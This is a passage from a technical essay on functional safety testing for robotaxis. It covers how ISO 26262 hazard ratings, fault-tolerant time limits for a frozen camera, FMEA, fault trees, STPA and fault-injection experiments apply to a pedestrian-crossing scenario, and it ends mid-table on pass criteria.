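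The doubt matters because exposure can change the grade a great deal. Suppose the developer argues that the situation is much narrower than "a city street", because a pedestrian has to step out when the car is already close. If that justifies E2, the sum falls to 8 and the safety goal gets ASIL B. Werling and colleagues give the same ratings to an example in a traffic jam, where the car in front steers around a vehicle stopped between two lanes and the automated car behind it must not hit that vehicle. They assume one such encounter in 50 hours of operation and rate it S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B.

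One encounter in 50 hours may be E2 or E3, depending on how many hours the vehicle is driven. The standard's guidance describes E2 as a few times a year for most drivers, and E3 as once a month or more. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would have six encounters, which fits E2. A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would have about 73 a year, or six a month, which fits E3 better and would raise the grade to ASIL C.

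Defining situations narrowly can also lower a grade without making anyone safer. A developer could split "a pedestrian steps out in front of the car" into twenty variants by type of street, time of day and age of the pedestrian. Each variant would be rare enough for a low E, although the car would meet pedestrians as often as before. Werling and colleagues mention that a more specific scenario can lower E, and suggest using one where the permitted reading of C would otherwise overstate the risk. That use is reasonable, but the grade still depends on how the analyst defines the scenario.

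Better data would reduce disagreement. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, propose estimating how often scenarios occur from abstracted recordings of production cars. They also note that ISO 21448 requires allowing for dependence between a scenario and the condition that triggers a failure. If low sun blinds the camera mainly during the morning rush, when the crossings are full, multiplying the average frequency of glare by the average frequency of full crossings would underestimate the risk. Their method was still in development, and they had not yet decided how to represent the correlations.

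*Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, offers a method and example ratings for collision hazards. It is of limited use for a robotaxi because it covers motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes and follows the 2011 edition of ISO 26262.

### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 was developed around cars with drivers, and accounts of it differ on whose reactions count towards controllability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a definition that mentions only the driver. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* also refers to the driver and expressly excludes the vehicle's own electronics. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) and Werling and colleagues also count the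 reactions of other people in traffic.

The wider reading changes some ratings. If an empty robotaxi brakes hard for a ghost object on an open road, the driver behind can often brake too, so the event might be rated C1 or C2. The wider reading makes little difference at the crossing. In the opening scene, the car is about 26 m away when the pedestrian steps out, which leaves the pedestrian about 1.9 seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing and get out of the way. The standard's guidance assigns C3 when fewer than 90% of people would avoid the harm, and few engineers would argue that 90% of pedestrians would avoid it here.

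*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* holds that controllability (C) generally rises to C3, the top of the scale, from automation level 3 upwards. Level 3 is the type of system BMW built, and level 4 needs no driver within its operational design domain. The person in the car may have no training, or may be blind. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* says that high ASILs become unavoidable, and that parts carried over from older vehicles must meet higher requirements than they were designed for. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator by Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), also notes that the ASIL of some hazards depends on the automation level.

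The objection to a blanket C3 is that it treats a robotaxi with an excellent fallback the same as one with none. Some researchers therefore count the vehicle's own reactions toward controllability. Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, define controllability as the ability to avoid harm through timely reactions of the vehicle. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) refers to the ability of "the driver or system".

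Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, have the most developed version. They split controllability into transferability, which is how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback in time, and predictability, which is how well people nearby can anticipate its movements. Each has four classes, T0 to T3 and P0 to P3, with 0 the best. They combine the classes as

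C = min(3, T + penalty),

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A robotaxi with a reliable but limited fallback (T1) and fairly predictable movements (P1) would get C1. With S3 and E4 the sum would be 8, for ASIL B instead of D.

The ASIL determines how carefully engineers must build the safety measures, including the fallback. If a good fallback lowers the ASIL, engineers may build it with less care, and it may then no longer be good enough to justify the lower ASIL. In the extreme case, a T0 fallback gives C0, and the hazard has no ASIL.

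Shinde and colleagues recognize this danger and forbid developers to count the same fallback both as controllability and as a measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL, unless the fallback's availability is part of the item's definition. They present their class as supplementary evidence that does not change the official procedure. But they also want it to inform the choice of C, and it could hardly do that without sometimes lowering the ASIL. Developers can avoid this circular reasoning by keeping C3 for the crossing and using the transferability results to show that the fallback works.

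The proposal is more persuasive as a way of reporting fallback tests. A developer must state the operating conditions, the family of faults, the time taken to detect the fault, and the success rate with its confidence interval, then compare the class claimed from the design with the class the tests support. For a robotaxi designed to pull over whenever a camera reports a fault, the developer might claim T1. If the camera freezes and no monitor detects it, the fallback never starts, so the tests support only T3. Under the proposal, a gap of two classes makes the claim invalid for that fault unless the developer changes the design or restricts where the car drives.

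The standard has not adopted any of this. Juez Uriagereka and colleagues expected a future edition to adapt the definition to highly automated driving, and ISO now lists the 2018 edition of Part 3 as due for revision.

### What the ASIL applies to

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe an ASIL D as the degree of rigour that developers need, for instance in testing techniques and documentation. It gives no information about fault strength, although it is sometimes taken as a reason to inject very strong faults. The rating applies first to the safety goal, and the requirements that engineers derive from the goal inherit it. One goal can lead to many requirements. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, arrived at five safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements.

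At the crossing, a requirement to detect a frozen camera would inherit ASIL D from the goal of not driving into an occupied crossing. The grade then affects how engineers specify, build and check the monitor. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, and how strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. They estimate that for a neural network that has a specification but can't be interpreted, only about a quarter of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97% of the testing methods (both weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them). Engineers working to a high ASIL for a learned policy therefore rely heavily on tests, but the ASIL doesn't specify how strong the injected faults should be.

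The drop from E4 to E2 shows why the ASIL cannot determine how strong the injected fault should be. The ASIL falls from D to B because the car meets the situation less often, but the braking distance stays the same. When a pedestrian does step out, the longest freeze the car can tolerate is also the same, so an ASIL B does not justify injecting a shorter one.

Nor does an allowed failure probability supply the missing number. In the traffic-jam example, Werling and colleagues multiply four factors to get the rate of fatal injuries:

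rate = 0.02 encounters per hour × p × 1.0 × 0.1

Here p is the probability that the car fails to react, 1.0 is the probability of a collision if it doesn't react, and 0.1 is the probability that the collision is fatal. With these illustrative inputs, p can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the rate at one per billion hours. They stress that this figure doesn't convert directly into an ASIL. The figure is relevant to failure-rate targets because it limits how often the car may fail, but it doesn't determine how long a freeze the car must survive.

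### How stale an image may be

The limit on how long a sensor may freeze has to be based on the car's motion. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time a system can carry a fault before a hazardous event, and Juez Uriagereka and colleagues measured one in simulation. Their urban car took a bend at a city junction at up to 45 km/h while its satellite positioning failed. The lane was 2.5 m wide and the car 1.19 m, which left 0.655 m on each side. They varied the duration of the fault and checked whether the car strayed more than 0.655 m or its steering reached its limit. The car tolerated a permanent positioning failure for 177 milliseconds, during which it would travel about 2.2 m at 45 km/h.

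The same reasoning works for the frozen camera. Take slightly different figures from those in the opening scene: a live camera would first show the pedestrian at a distance of 30 m instead of 26 m, the car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 7, and 0.5 seconds pass between a fresh image and full braking. At 13.9 m/s the car needs:

- 13.9 × 0.5, or about 7 m, to react
- 13.9² / (2 × 6), or about 16 m, to brake to a stop

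That makes 23 m, which leaves 7 m of slack. The car covers 7 m in about 0.5 seconds, so the image may be stale for at most about 0.5 seconds. In general the limit is

t = d/v − r − v/(2a),

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible, v the speed, r the reaction time and a the braking deceleration.

The delay starts when a live camera would have shown the pedestrian, which may be some time after the freeze begins. If the camera freezes one second before the pedestrian steps out, that second adds no delay, because the crossing is still empty. But a limit that has to hold whenever the pedestrian appears must assume that the freeze begins just before the pedestrian comes into view, so its whole duration counts.

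If a freeze is shorter than the limit, a policy that relies entirely on the camera can wait for the next live image and still stop. During a longer freeze, the car has to brake using lidar or radar data, or a monitor has to detect the freeze in time. The robotaxi's earlier claim covered freezes of up to 1.5 seconds, which is well beyond what the camera alone could support.

Impact speed rises quickly once the limit is exceeded. If the image is stale for 0.75 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 23 km/h, and if it is stale for a full second, at about 33 km/h. Fault intensity therefore affects harm in this range, but the S3 rating does not change, because it assumes no braking at all.

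The limit is also very sensitive to its assumptions. The table changes only the braking deceleration.

| Braking (m/s²) | Braking distance | Slack | Longest stale image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.1 m | 11.0 m | 0.79 s |
| 7 | 13.8 m | 9.3 m | 0.67 s |
| 6 | 16.1 m | 7.0 m | 0.50 s |
| 5 | 19.3 m | 3.7 m | 0.27 s |
| 4 | 24.2 m | none | none |

Losing 1 m/s² of braking, as might happen on a damp road, nearly halves the limit. At 4 m/s² the car can't stop in time even with a perfect camera, so it has to approach crossings more slowly. Speed has a similarly large effect. With braking back at 6 m/s², the limit is about 1.3 seconds at 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h there is no slack. Speed and road surface largely determine the limit, so a figure such as "0.5 seconds" is incomplete without them.

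### What a pass at "level 3" means

Image corruption benchmarks instead set intensity at fixed levels. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs at five levels each, and later benchmarks have copied the format. Fixed levels suit these benchmarks because their purpose is to compare models on equal terms. If two policies face the same corrupted images at level 3 and only one passes, that is a fair reason to prefer it in that respect.

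Treating the level as a safety margin can mislead a developer, because the delay a car can tolerate depends on how hard it brakes. At 10 images per second, the four delay levels in the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. A constant delay makes every image stale by the same amount, so the formula for the freeze applies here too. On a road where the car brakes at 6 m/s², the limit is 0.5 seconds, so a policy can pass the 0.4-second delay of level 3 just by waiting for the late image. Where the car brakes at only 5 m/s², the limit is 0.27 seconds, and the same policy would fail level 3.

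The levels rank each fault's settings, but they don't measure danger on a common scale. Level 3 of one fault is therefore not equivalent to level 3 of another, and passing level 3 out of 5 doesn't make a policy 60% robust.

Even for a single fault, a pass at level 3 doesn't guarantee a pass at level 2. A heavily darkened image may trigger a monitor and make the car slow down, while a slightly darkened one may hide a pedestrian in dark clothes without triggering it. Testing only the strongest level would then miss the more dangerous one.

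A tester can convert the intensity of mud, fog or noise into a distance, since these faults have no duration to compare with a time limit. Werling and colleagues describe each sensor channel's performance by the shortest distance at which it detects an obstacle accurately enough. They treat this distance as a continuous quantity because even a late detection can reduce the collision speed. At the crossing, the car needs 23 m to react and stop. The tester can add mud in small steps and record how far the car is from the pedestrian when it first detects them. The most mud the car can tolerate is the amount that reduces this distance from 30 m to 23 m. An end-to-end policy may have no detection to record. For such a policy, the tester can instead measure where full braking begins, which must be at least 16 m before the pedestrian.

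## Tracing hazards back to the sensor faults that cause them

The safety goal that the car shall not drive into an occupied crossing is rated ASIL D, if the exposure rating stands, but it contains nothing about cameras. To derive a list of faults from the goal, engineers can work upward from the sensor's parts, work downward from the collision, or take each driving command and ask when it would be dangerous. The choice matters because each method misses faults that another finds.

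### Upward from the camera's parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail, work out the causes and effects, rank the failures by risk and fix the worst. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) extended the camera analysis mentioned earlier. For each failure, they recorded which of five camera parts it affected, that part's input and output, and the effect on the picture.

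For the robotaxi, an engineer can add the effect at the crossing and the fault to inject. The first four rows below use Ceccarelli and Secci's failure modes, and the last two are additions.

| Part | Failure mode | Data received | Possible effect at the crossing | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Dirt on the glass | Altered image | Dirt hides the pedestrian | Dirt patches of increasing size |
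| Image sensor | Dead pixels | Altered image | Usually none | 1 to 500 black pixels |
| Colour filter | Filter stops working | Grey image | Pedestrian blends into the background | Image without colour |
| Image processor | No response | No image | Policy must drive without the camera | Missing images |
| Image memory | Stops updating | Old image, new time stamp | Car drives on | Frozen image |
| Lidar connector | Comes loose | No point cloud | Lidar can't correct a wrong camera image | Missing point cloud |

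Ceccarelli and Secci's table has no row for a frozen image. Every effect in it is either "altered image" or "no image", and neither describes a picture that is intact but out of date. They mention freezing only in passing, as a possible result of the processor failing to correct lens distortion, and they left that failure out of their experiments because their test images didn't come from wide-angle cameras. A developer who treated the table as complete would never inject a frozen image in the crossing scene. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues includes the fault under driver software, which lies outside the five camera parts. The faults an FMEA identifies therefore depend on where engineers draw the boundary of the component and whether they record effects on timing.

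Ceccarelli and Secci had no reliable data for ranking the failures by risk, so they turned the failures into 130 test configurations and measured how six object detectors performed. Nearly half of the configurations are dirt patterns (36) or levels of blur (25), so a high pass rate over all 130 would mainly reflect how well a detector handles dirt and blur. The researchers also skipped failures that produce no image. This is reasonable for testing object detectors, which need an image to process, but a robotaxi still has to respond when its camera fails this way.

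### Downward from the collision

An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, but the danger of a frozen camera depends on the lidar, the radar and any monitor. Fault tree analysis can handle such combinations. The engineer writes the unwanted event at the top and works out what would be enough to cause it. Under an AND gate, every condition must hold. Under an OR gate, one is enough. This simplified tree for the crossing leaves out failures of the brakes themselves:

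```
Car hits a pedestrian on the crossing
AND
|-- A pedestrian is on the crossing
|-- The camera image shows no pedestrian
|   OR
|   |-- The image is frozen (F)
|   |-- The image arrives late
|   |-- Dirt or low sun hides the pedestrian
|-- No monitor makes the car brake in time (M)
|-- Lidar and radar do not make the car brake in time
    OR
    |-- Their data do not show the pedestrian (L)
    |-- The policy disregards their data (I)
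```

The engineer uses the tree to derive minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the frozen camera gives two, {F, M, L} and {F, M, I}. To test {F, M, L}, a tester freezes the camera and removes the pedestrian from the lidar and radar data in the same run, a combination that doesn't appear in the FMEA table. To test {F, M, I}, the tester freezes only the camera and checks whether the policy brakes using the other sensors' data. In both tests, the monitor has to miss the freeze.

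Engineers often multiply the probabilities of the events in a cut set, which is valid only if the events are independent. The failure of a shared power supply could disable the camera and the lidar together, and fog could degrade both. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists preventing such common-mode faults among the main difficulties of using redundancy with machine learning.

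A fault tree covers only the faults that can cause its top event. If the radar reports a ghost pedestrian and the car brakes sharply in front of a truck, nobody on the crossing is hurt, so this fault doesn't appear in the tree. To find it, the engineer would have to recognize rear-end collisions as a hazard and draw a second tree for them.

### Commands that are unsafe in context

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats driving as a control loop in which software sends commands and sensors report the results. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the loop and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, badly timed, or too short or too long. They then look for the causes of each unsafe action, which need not include a broken part.

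For the braking command, the analysis might produce this table:

| Situation | No braking, or late braking | Braking ends too soon | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing, car can still stop | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Crossing empty, nobody close behind | Safe | Safe | Needless but safe |
| Crossing empty, truck close behind | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

For each unsafe cell, the engineer asks what sensor data could cause the policy to act that way. Frozen, late or missing images could prevent braking in the first row. If an intermittent fault removes the pedestrian from the data after the car has begun to brake, the car could release the brakes too soon. In the last row, the cause could be a ghost pedestrian in the data.

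*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended version of STPA to a highway driving system. One unsafe action it identifies is failing to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed, and a possible cause is that the software prioritizes the wrong sensor. The same conflict occurs at the crossing when the camera shows an empty road and the lidar shows a pedestrian. The fault tree includes this only as event I, without explaining it. In an STPA, the engineer also asks why the policy would disregard the lidar.

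The methods would probably find different faults in the crossing scene:

| Fault | FMEA of the camera | Fault tree for the collision | STPA of the braking command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken colour filter | Found | Found only if the tree extends to camera parts | Probably missed |
| Frozen image | Found if effects include timing | Found | Found |
| Frozen image and lidar loss together | Missed | Found | Found if engineers look for combined causes |
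| Ghost pedestrian with a truck behind | Missed | Missed | Found |

Kou and colleagues rate STPA as better than FMEA and fault trees for analysing software, interactions between components, and hazards that arise without a fault, but also as more expensive. These ratings are their own judgements, and they give their extended version of STPA the best or joint-best rating in everything except cost. Still, the last two rows of the table give a developer a practical reason to combine methods.

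### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 adds triggering conditions to the list, such as the low sun that, in the first section, hid the pedestrian from a working camera. An engineer can put these conditions under the same OR gate in the fault tree as the frozen image, because either can leave the pedestrian out of the camera image. For a claim limited to dry streets in daylight, the engineer might add low sun and the deep shade under a bridge.

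Some triggering conditions affect the policy instead of the sensor. Patel and colleagues note that learned systems can react unpredictably to new events and inconsistently to similar inputs. A policy might miss a pedestrian under a large umbrella even when the camera image is perfect. This case involves no sensor fault, so it belongs among the driving conditions D of the robustness claim.

Testers have to turn a triggering condition into specific runs. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) describe the usual approach in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* A "logical" scenario gives ranges, and a "concrete" scenario picks values from them. In their example, a car drives through a city at 20–60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2–6 km/h. Testing five values for each speed takes 25 runs. Adding five sun angles makes 125, and adding five lengths of camera freeze makes 625.

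The standard aims to shrink the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous, but Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that it has no measure of how complete a set of scenarios is. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. A developer can therefore follow the standard carefully and still have no figure for how much of the danger their scenarios cover. Birkemeyer and colleagues also reviewed 159 articles published before 2023 and concluded that existing ways of generating scenarios did not meet the standard's requirements. Methods based on recorded data or optimisation concentrated on moving road users, though many sensor problems come from the weather.

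### The openpilot experiment

In an early experiment, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, 2018) tested whether hazard analysis helps testers choose when to inject a fault. They used openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Using STPA, a hazard analysis method, they identified three hazards: getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping for no reason, and leaving the lane.

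They then built a table of situations in which each command would be unsafe. For example, accelerating is unsafe when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and follows it by less than the safe headway, which they set at roughly two to three seconds. In the guided runs, the fault started only when such a situation arose and stopped when it ended. In the random runs, the same kinds of fault started at a random time and lasted until the end of the run.

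Both methods used 5,640 runs, divided equally among five scenarios in which the car approached or followed another vehicle.

| | Guided by STPA | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the fault became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Share of active faults that led to a hazard | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Share of all runs with a hazard | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Runs with a hazard but no alert | 402 | 877 |

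Rubaiyat and colleagues define hazard coverage as the share of active faults that lead to a hazard. The guided method scored higher on this measure, but that doesn't mean it found more of the possible hazards. In about a third of the guided runs, the chosen situation never arose, so the tester injected no fault. Each run took about four and a half minutes, for a total of roughly 423 hours per method, and random timing produced more hazards in that time. It also produced more than twice as many hazards without an alert, which are particularly relevant to silent faults.

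The results also varied by fault. Rain on the camera image led to a hazard in 92.9% of active guided injections and 67.5% of random ones. When the radar lost sight of the vehicle ahead, the guided rate was lower, at 8.3% against 32.5% for random injections. One plausible reason is that the random faults lasted until the end of the run, while a guided fault stopped when the dangerous situation passed. The two methods differed in the timing and duration of the fault, and the experiment can't separate the effects. A fairer comparison would use the same fault duration for both methods and count the hours of simulation needed to find each distinct hazard.

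The camera results are weak evidence about openpilot itself. Its vision software was not open source, so Rubaiyat and colleagues built their own lane detector using a small neural network with ten nodes in its hidden layer. They concluded that openpilot tolerated sensor faults poorly, and called for more experiments on whether guided injection works better.

Faults in the camera's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead caused no hazards, because the cruise control relied mainly on radar. When the radar was wrong, a correct camera estimate didn't prevent collisions. An engineer who assumed that either sensor could make up for the other would have joined the two faults with an AND gate, but the software behaved as if only the radar mattered.

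### Automating the step from hazard to fault

*FaultGene* (2026) uses language models to speed up the preparation of fault tests for hardware-in-the-loop testing. Its generator prepares a fault type in 10 minutes, instead of an estimated 12 hours by hand. Its simulations also suggest that the harm from a sensor fault depends heavily on the driving situation. Faults did the least damage when the car was following another vehicle, more in large curves, and the most during overtaking. The ADDT simulations by Yu and colleagues showed the same order. The openpilot experiment used only car-following scenarios, so it may have missed the situations in which sensor faults are most dangerous, although it tested a different driving system from the other two studies.

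*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a useful format for recording injected faults. Each is a set of five values,

F = (τ, a, d, s, h),

where τ is the fault type, a the condition that activates it, d its duration, s its strength and h the hazard that the tester expects. The experiments corrupt high-level instructions, for example by making the car skip a checkpoint, but the format suits sensor faults too. For the crossing, τ is a frozen camera with fresh time stamps, a is a pedestrian about to step out when the car is less than 40 m away, d is 1.5 seconds, s is a complete freeze, and h is a failure to brake. Recording h before the run helps a reviewer trace every injection back to the hazard analysis and notice hazards for which there is no injection.

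In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a language model derives fault tests from written safety requirements. The experiments compared each faulty run with a fault-free one. Delayed data from the accelerator pedal sensor caused unacceptable engine speeds. A separate test combined a delay in one sensor with a stuck value in another. These tests concern engine and vehicle speed, for which engineers can specify acceptable values. Specifying acceptable values for a network that interprets images is much harder.

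### Components without a specification

The method is hard to apply to a learned policy because of event I in the fault tree, "the policy disregards their data". If a programmed planner had the rule "brake for any object that any sensor reports on the path", an engineer could read it and remove event I from the tree. A neural network has no such rule to read, and nobody has specified what it should output when half the camera image is missing.

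The policy's response to a fault can greatly change the hazard rate calculated from the tree. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera freezes once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one freeze in a hundred, so an undetected freeze happens once in a million hours. If the policy disregards the lidar in one of every thousand undetected freezes, the car loses its ability to stop for a pedestrian about once in a billion hours. If the policy disregards the lidar in half of them, this happens once in two million hours. The fraction of freezes in which the policy disregards the lidar therefore changes the rate by a factor of 500, and the engineer can't find that fraction by drawing the tree in more detail.

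Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data can't replace the missing specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set is finite and dangerous cases may be rare in it. They estimate that without a specification, about half of ISO 26262's methods for verifying and testing software no longer apply, even if engineers can interpret the model.

Developers could add half-images to the training data, with braking as the desired response, and this would probably help. Delseny and colleagues accept that data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function, but they require the data to be complete and correct, as a written specification should be. Salay and Czarnecki object that nobody can guarantee this. The added half-images, for example, would not specify what the policy should do when a third of the picture is missing.

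Ordinary inputs can cause this problem too. Delseny and colleagues try to define "pedestrian" and find that one dictionary's definition, "person going on foot", excludes wheelchair users. Replacing the word with "person" includes them, but then "person" needs a definition. The same ambiguity can affect conventional software, but it matters more when a system has to find people in raw pixels.

One reply is to treat the network as a single block and specify how the car as a whole must behave. An engineer can require the car to slow down when half the image is missing without knowing how the network interprets the other half. Delseny and colleagues recommend specifying behaviour in abnormal conditions for the whole system. They describe monitors that check a network's inputs and outputs and can switch to a simpler, more dependable controller. This approach works well for missing data, and often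 for frozen data, but is less convincing for subtle corruption. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues considered detectors for unfamiliar inputs a research topic with no guarantee of reliability.

Treating the network as one block also hides why it fails. Kou and colleagues therefore divide it into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and extend STPA back to the choice of training scenarios. They assign nine of their 14 example unsafe actions to gathering scenarios, preparing data or training. One of the nine is leaving out abrupt changes of light at tunnel entrances. For the robotaxi, a similar omission would be never training the policy on scenes in which the camera is frozen but the lidar is right. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had already proposed a related method, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops to STPA. Kou and colleagues' version suits end-to-end systems that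 keep recognisable modules. It can suggest which faults to inject, but they tested none, so it doesn't show how a policy will respond.

Another approach is to set requirements on the network's outputs. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) pairs a driving scenario with a pattern of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. If the car at the crossing can tolerate a delay of 0.5 seconds, as assumed earlier, and its camera takes 10 images per second, the perception software must detect the pedestrian in at least one of the first six images taken after the pedestrian appears. This requirement applies whether a missed detection is caused by a freeze, mud or a mistake by the network.

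Such requirements can also show how strong an injected fault should be. Salay and colleagues cite a requirement from another study that the system must locate pedestrians at a crossing to within 50 cm. At a distance of 26 m, rotating the camera by about 1.1° is enough to cause a 50 cm error (26 × tan 1.1° ≈ 0.5 m). A tester should therefore inject rotations smaller and larger than 1.1°.

Engineers can also convert an error rate into failures per hour. In an example by Delseny and colleagues, a network misses one obstacle in a thousand and meets one a minute in a city, so it fails 0.06 times an hour. But these calculations need an output that engineers can check, which some end-to-end policies lack. Salay and colleagues assume that all other components work as designed, so a developer has to add the camera's failure rate.

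The remaining option is to find the failure modes by experiment. Ceccarelli and Secci did this when they lacked data for an FMEA ranking, and Tian and colleagues use automated search to choose the faults. In the fault tree, such tests can replace the unknown probability of event I with a measured one. However, the measurement applies only to the scenes and faults tested, and a network may react differently to a slightly different patch of mud.

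The coverage premise, that the chosen faults include the dangerous ones, is therefore much easier to defend for some faults than for others. A simple camera freeze can be described by its start time and duration. The robotaxi takes about 2.9 seconds to cover the last 40 m to the crossing. In steps of 0.1 seconds, testing 29 start times across that interval and 15 durations up to 1.5 seconds takes 435 runs per scene. A developer can run them all, repeat them in other scenes, and make a good case that the tests cover that fault within the claimed limits. The same approach works for delays and complete losses of data. It doesn't work for dirt, fog or damaged pixels, because there are far too many possible images to test, and without a specification, passing on two similar images doesn't establish that the policy would pass on one in between.

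## What counts as surviving a fault, and how learned policies have performed

A developer who runs all 435 frozen-camera tests still has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose the robotaxi in one run stops in front of the crossing and never moves again. The pedestrian is safe, but the passenger and the cars behind are stuck. The pass criterion determines whether that run supports a robustness claim.

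### Driving on, slowing down or stopping

A policy can survive a fault by driving as it would have without the fault. At the crossing, the policy would detect the pedestrian with lidar and radar, brake, wait, and then continue to its destination at normal speed. Passengers would prefer this outcome, but it leaves the car exposed to a second fault, because the car is still travelling at 50 km/h with one fewer working sensor.

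The car can also keep driving with reduced speed or scope, for example by slowing to 30 km/h and no longer overtaking. Under the assumptions that gave a limit of 0.5 seconds at 50 km/h, the car can tolerate a stale camera image for about 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h, which is longer than many temporary freezes last. If the freeze is permanent and no other sensor shows the pedestrian, the car still hits the pedestrian, though at a lower speed.

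Finally, the vehicle can detect the fault and come to a safe stop, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The learned policy may contribute nothing to this, since a separate monitor can detect the fault and a simple program can stop the car. The developer should therefore word any claim based on such stops as a claim about the whole vehicle.

*Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an automated racing car that follows an explicit rule for responding to sensor loss. The car drives normally while it has its inertial sensor, wheel-speed data, a dedicated speed sensor and at least one source of absolute position (satellite or lidar). If it loses only the dedicated speed sensor, it enters a degraded mode. If it loses the inertial sensor, the wheel-speed data or both sources of position, it makes an emergency stop.

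With such a rule, a tester knows before each run which outcome to expect. But a sensor counts as lost only when its data drop out or time out. A sensor that kept repeating its last reading with fresh time stamps could still count as available, and the car would then drive on normally.

### The time available and the place to stop

Under ISO 26262, a system must detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval. In the opening scene, the robotaxi has about 1.9 seconds between the freeze and the last moment at which hard braking keeps it off the crossing. At 10 images per second, a monitor that waits for ten identical images uses one second of that time. Waiting for twenty would take two seconds, which is too late for any fallback to keep the robotaxi off the crossing.

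Late detection also forces the car to brake harder, which endangers whoever is behind. The table is calculated for a following driver who is also travelling at 50 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Time from freeze to braking | Braking needed to stop short of the crossing | Gap the following driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.9 m/s² | 6 m |
| 1.0 s | 3.7 m/s² | 11 m |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 18 m |
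| 1.9 s | 7.1 m/s² | 23 m |

A driver following one second behind the robotaxi has a gap of about 14 m. That driver can stop in time if the robotaxi starts braking within a second of the freeze, but hits it if the robotaxi starts braking after 1.5 seconds. A simulation with no traffic behind the robotaxi would record a pass in every row.

A stopped car can still be dangerous. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the roadway. It also reports that contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and caused sudden, dangerous stops. Neither account attributes the stops to a sensor, but a fallback triggered by a sensor fault could have the same result. Tests of one car at a time can also miss blockages like the one in Wuhan. If a software update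 installs a faulty camera driver across a whole fleet, each car may stop without hitting anything, but together they may block the streets.

A stopping criterion should therefore cover where the vehicle stops as well as its speed. At an occupied crossing, the robotaxi has to stop in its lane. Once the pedestrian has passed, it should pull over if it still can with its remaining sensors, and the tester should run the simulation long enough to see whether it does.

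### One run, different verdicts

Suppose the pedestrian is walking 2 m beyond the near edge of the crossing. The camera freezes, and the policy recognizes the pedestrian from lidar a little late, so it starts braking at 7 m/s² about 2.0 seconds after the freeze. The car stops 1 m onto the crossing and 1 m short of the pedestrian. The camera then recovers, the pedestrian walks on, and the car drives to its destination.

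The run passes a test for collisions and a test for mission success. It fails a test for rule violations if the rule is to stop before an occupied crossing. It also does badly on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, or how long until impact if nobody changes speed. For a car that brakes steadily at a and stops a distance g short of the pedestrian, the gap at speed v is g + v²/(2a), so

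time to collision = g/v + v/(2a).

The smallest value is √(2g/a), reached when v = √(2ag). With g = 1 m and a = 7 m/s², it is about 0.5 seconds.

In another run, by comparison, a monitor detects the freeze, and the car starts braking at 3 m/s² half a second after the freeze. It stops about 1 m before the crossing and stays there until the simulation ends. The table uses an assumed time-to-collision threshold of one second.

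| Criterion | Late braking, then drives on | Early stop, never restarts |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Pass | Pass |
| Stops before an occupied crossing | Fail | Pass |
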